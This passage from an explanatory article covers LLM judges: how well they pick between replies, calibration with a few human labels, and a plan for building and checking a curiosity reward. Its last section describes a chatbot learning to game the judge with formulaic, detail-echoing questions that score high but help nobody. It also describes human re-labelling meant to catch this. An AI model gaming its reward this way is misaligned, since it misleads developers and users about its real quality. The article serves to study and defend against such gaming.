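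$$0.47 \approx 0.53\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81} + 0.27\sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.41 + 0.06$$

Only 0.06 of the 0.47 reflects any ability to choose between replies.

Ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both replies the same score in 66.5% of pairs. If four replies have a true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the developer has to pick at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

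Easy cases can hide the weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful reply for each message, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery rose to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at choosing between the ordinary replies.

He also tested five judges on 500 of the messages.

| Judge | Correlation, all replies | Correlation, same message | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
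| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The reference scores are a weak point. Landesberg took them from an earlier data release, and the kinds of reply match those in a benchmark from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), where GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. Landesberg's scores are therefore probably a model's opinions too, and GPT-5.2 may have done well partly because it is related to that model. GPT-5's results are hard to reconcile with this, since its recovery was 21.0% in the main test but 79.8% in a pilot with 40 messages. The exact figures deserve little trust, but all five judges had a lower correlation within messages than overall.

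Asking the judge to compare replies directly may help. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when GPT-4.1 mini compared all six pairs of four replies, recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% when it scored each reply separately, and the comparisons used more than twice as much text. A developer should test a judge on the same kind of choice it will make in use.

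Landesberg didn't train any models, but reinforcement learning also depends on differences between replies to the same message, so it would probably have a similar problem. His closest imitation of training data used four replies from one model to each of 24 messages. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was 2.2%.

### Correcting a cheap judge with a few labels

Human labels are expensive, so developers may want to use a few of them to correct a large number of cheap scores. Landesberg and Narayan first fit a curve $f$ that converts the judge's score $S$ into the label $Y$ that a better rater would be expected to give. For each new model, they then collect a small random sample of labels to check whether the curve still works. The corrected average for $n$ replies, $m$ of them labelled, is

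$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(Y_j - f(S_j)\bigr)$$

Suppose the curve predicts that people would give a new model's 1,000 replies an average of 3.6 out of 5. People then rate 100 of the replies, and their ratings average 0.4 below the predictions for those replies, so the corrected average is 3.2. If the differences between ratings and predictions have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error from 100 labels is 0.1. The gap is therefore very unlikely to be chance, and the developer can conclude that the old curve overrates this model.

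Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model for this check. In their benchmark of 4,961 messages, the curve worked for three of the four new models they checked but overrated the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With labels for only 5% of the replies, the method ranked pairs of models correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. However, the "better rater" was GPT-5, so these results show that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one but leave open whether either agrees with people.

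Calibration doesn't help a judge choose between replies, because a calibration curve that only rises leaves them in the same order. When Landesberg applied such a curve to his five judges, recovery fell by only about 0.3 percentage points.

Changing the judge also requires recalibration. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a fixed set of conversations that people have scored, then rescaling its scores to have the same mean and standard deviation as people's scores. If people's scores have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge's have a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 4.6 from the judge becomes 3.2 + 0.8 × (4.6 − 4.1)/0.5 = 4.0. This puts the scores on the same scale, but the judge may still be rating a different quality than people did.

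### A plan for a curiosity score

Suppose a developer wants to reward a chatbot for curiosity. The plan below combines steps from separate studies, none of which tested them together, and its amounts of data are only illustrative.

The developer starts by defining the behaviour. Using Borah and colleagues' classification of questions, the scale for a reply might be:

- 0: it asks the user nothing.
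- 1: it asks only ordinary questions, such as whether to continue.
- 2: it asks a curious question that would suit almost anyone with the same topic.
- 3: it asks a curious question that depends on what this user said.

Only the best question counts, so the chatbot can't raise its score just by asking more questions. The definition also has to settle borderline cases. It could count a request for facts as curious if the answer might change the explanation of the problem. The question about the drainage hole would then count.

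Specific definitions seem to help judges. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, used small models to score 195 simulated counselling sessions. A judge's scores correlated more strongly with experts' overall ratings when it was asked about the techniques on experts' rating forms (0.42) than when it was asked about general qualities such as empathy (0.32). But a narrow definition of curiosity based on question types misses curiosity that doesn't take the form of a question. If the resulting scale barely correlates with ratings from people who get no definition, the developer should call it a measure of question types.

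The developer next collects human labels by taking 300 user messages, having the chatbot write four replies to each, and asking five people to score every reply, for a total of 6,000 judgments. Having the raters repeat 600 of these two weeks later shows how often they change their minds. At 30 seconds per judgment, the work takes 55 hours, including the repeats. If one person's score has a reliability of 0.30, the average of five has a reliability of 0.68, which would limit even a perfect judge to a correlation of about 0.83 with that average. The developer can use 100 messages to improve the judge's instructions and keep the other 200 for the test.

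The sample should include awkward cases, such as sensitive, leading or confusing questions, because people and the judge disagreed mainly about these in Borah and colleagues' check. A model in training might well produce more of them, so a test with few would be too easy. The raters' main weakness is that they can't know which questions the user would have welcomed.

Before paying for all these labels, the developer can use a small trial to reject unsuitable judges. Hallmen and André ran each candidate on 30 sessions and excluded it if its scores hardly varied or often came in the wrong format. This catches a judge that gives everything a 3, but not one whose scores vary with something other than what it is meant to rate.

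The remaining judges then score the 200 test messages. The developer should decide in advance what correlation among replies to the same message is good enough. In Landesberg's data, recovering half the possible gain required a correlation of about 0.42. That is a reasonable starting point, but the right threshold depends on how much the replies differ and how noisy the labels are.

A developer can use small edits, like those Chen and colleagues made to scientific sentences, to test whether the judge rates the quality it was asked to rate. People have to confirm that each edit does what the developer intended, which takes time. The developer can also only test for tricks that someone has thought of.

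The plan also needs a criterion other than another opinion about how curious the reply sounds, such as whether the chatbot's question led to better help. To test this, the developer could randomly assign users to a chatbot that asks its highest-scoring question before advising them or to one that advises them immediately, and later ask them whether the advice solved their problem. The user's next message is easy to collect, but it is a weaker criterion because it may only answer the question.

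This test would be slow and expensive. Having the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of problems solved takes about 1,560 users in each group. The test would also measure whether the curiosity is useful, which is separate from whether it is curiosity. A user might enjoy an interesting question about basil that doesn't help their plant. If the developer values that enjoyment, the criterion should include it, and the developer has to decide this before seeing the results.

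### Labelling again after training

The agreement measured so far covers only replies that the chatbot wrote before it was trained to raise the judge's ratings. After some of that training, it might ask every user a question that mentions a detail from their message, such as "What made you choose basil?" The judge might give this a 3 because the question depends on what the user said, even if people find such questions pointless by the third conversation.

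The developer therefore pauses training at several points and collects new labels. At each pause, five people score 100 replies from the trained chatbot and 100 from the original, mixed together so that the raters don't know which is which. Each round adds 1,000 judgments, or about eight hours' work. Some of the replies should come from long conversations, where repeated habits show.

Suppose the calibrated judge and the raters both gave the original chatbot an average of 1.2. After training, the judge gives it 2.3 and the raters give it 1.6. The judge's average rose by 1.1 and the raters' by 0.4, so nearly two thirds of the apparent improvement is error by the raters' standard. Correcting the judge's average would give an accurate figure to publish, but it wouldn't make the judge safe to use as a reward. To use it that way, the developer has to measure the correlation within messages again,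 which requires several new replies to each message. If the correlation has fallen from 0.45 to 0.15, the developer should retrain the judge on the new labels or stop training the chatbot.

An average can also look right because the judge's errors cancel out, for example if it overrates questions to users who are saying goodnight and underrates them elsewhere. Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing predictions with labels separately for high and low scores, and the developer could do the same for different kinds of message. This requires more labels, since 100 replies divided evenly among ten kinds of message leave only ten replies for each kind.

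Their check detected a model instructed to be unhelpful, but they didn't test it on a chatbot that had learned from the judge's scores. Such a chatbot's faults may be much harder to see. A developer could use a limit on the judge's win rate, like Meta's, to decide when to collect labels, but not to determine whether the replies had improved.

If people score ten versions of the chatbot and the developer releases the one with the highest score, that score is probably too high, for the same reason that the best of 16 replies looks better than it is. The developer needs new human labels for the chosen version, using messages and raters that played no part in choosing it. Even those raters may like the same empty questions that the judge scores highly, so the developer should also repeat the randomised test with users on the trained chatbot before claiming that its curiosity helps anyone.
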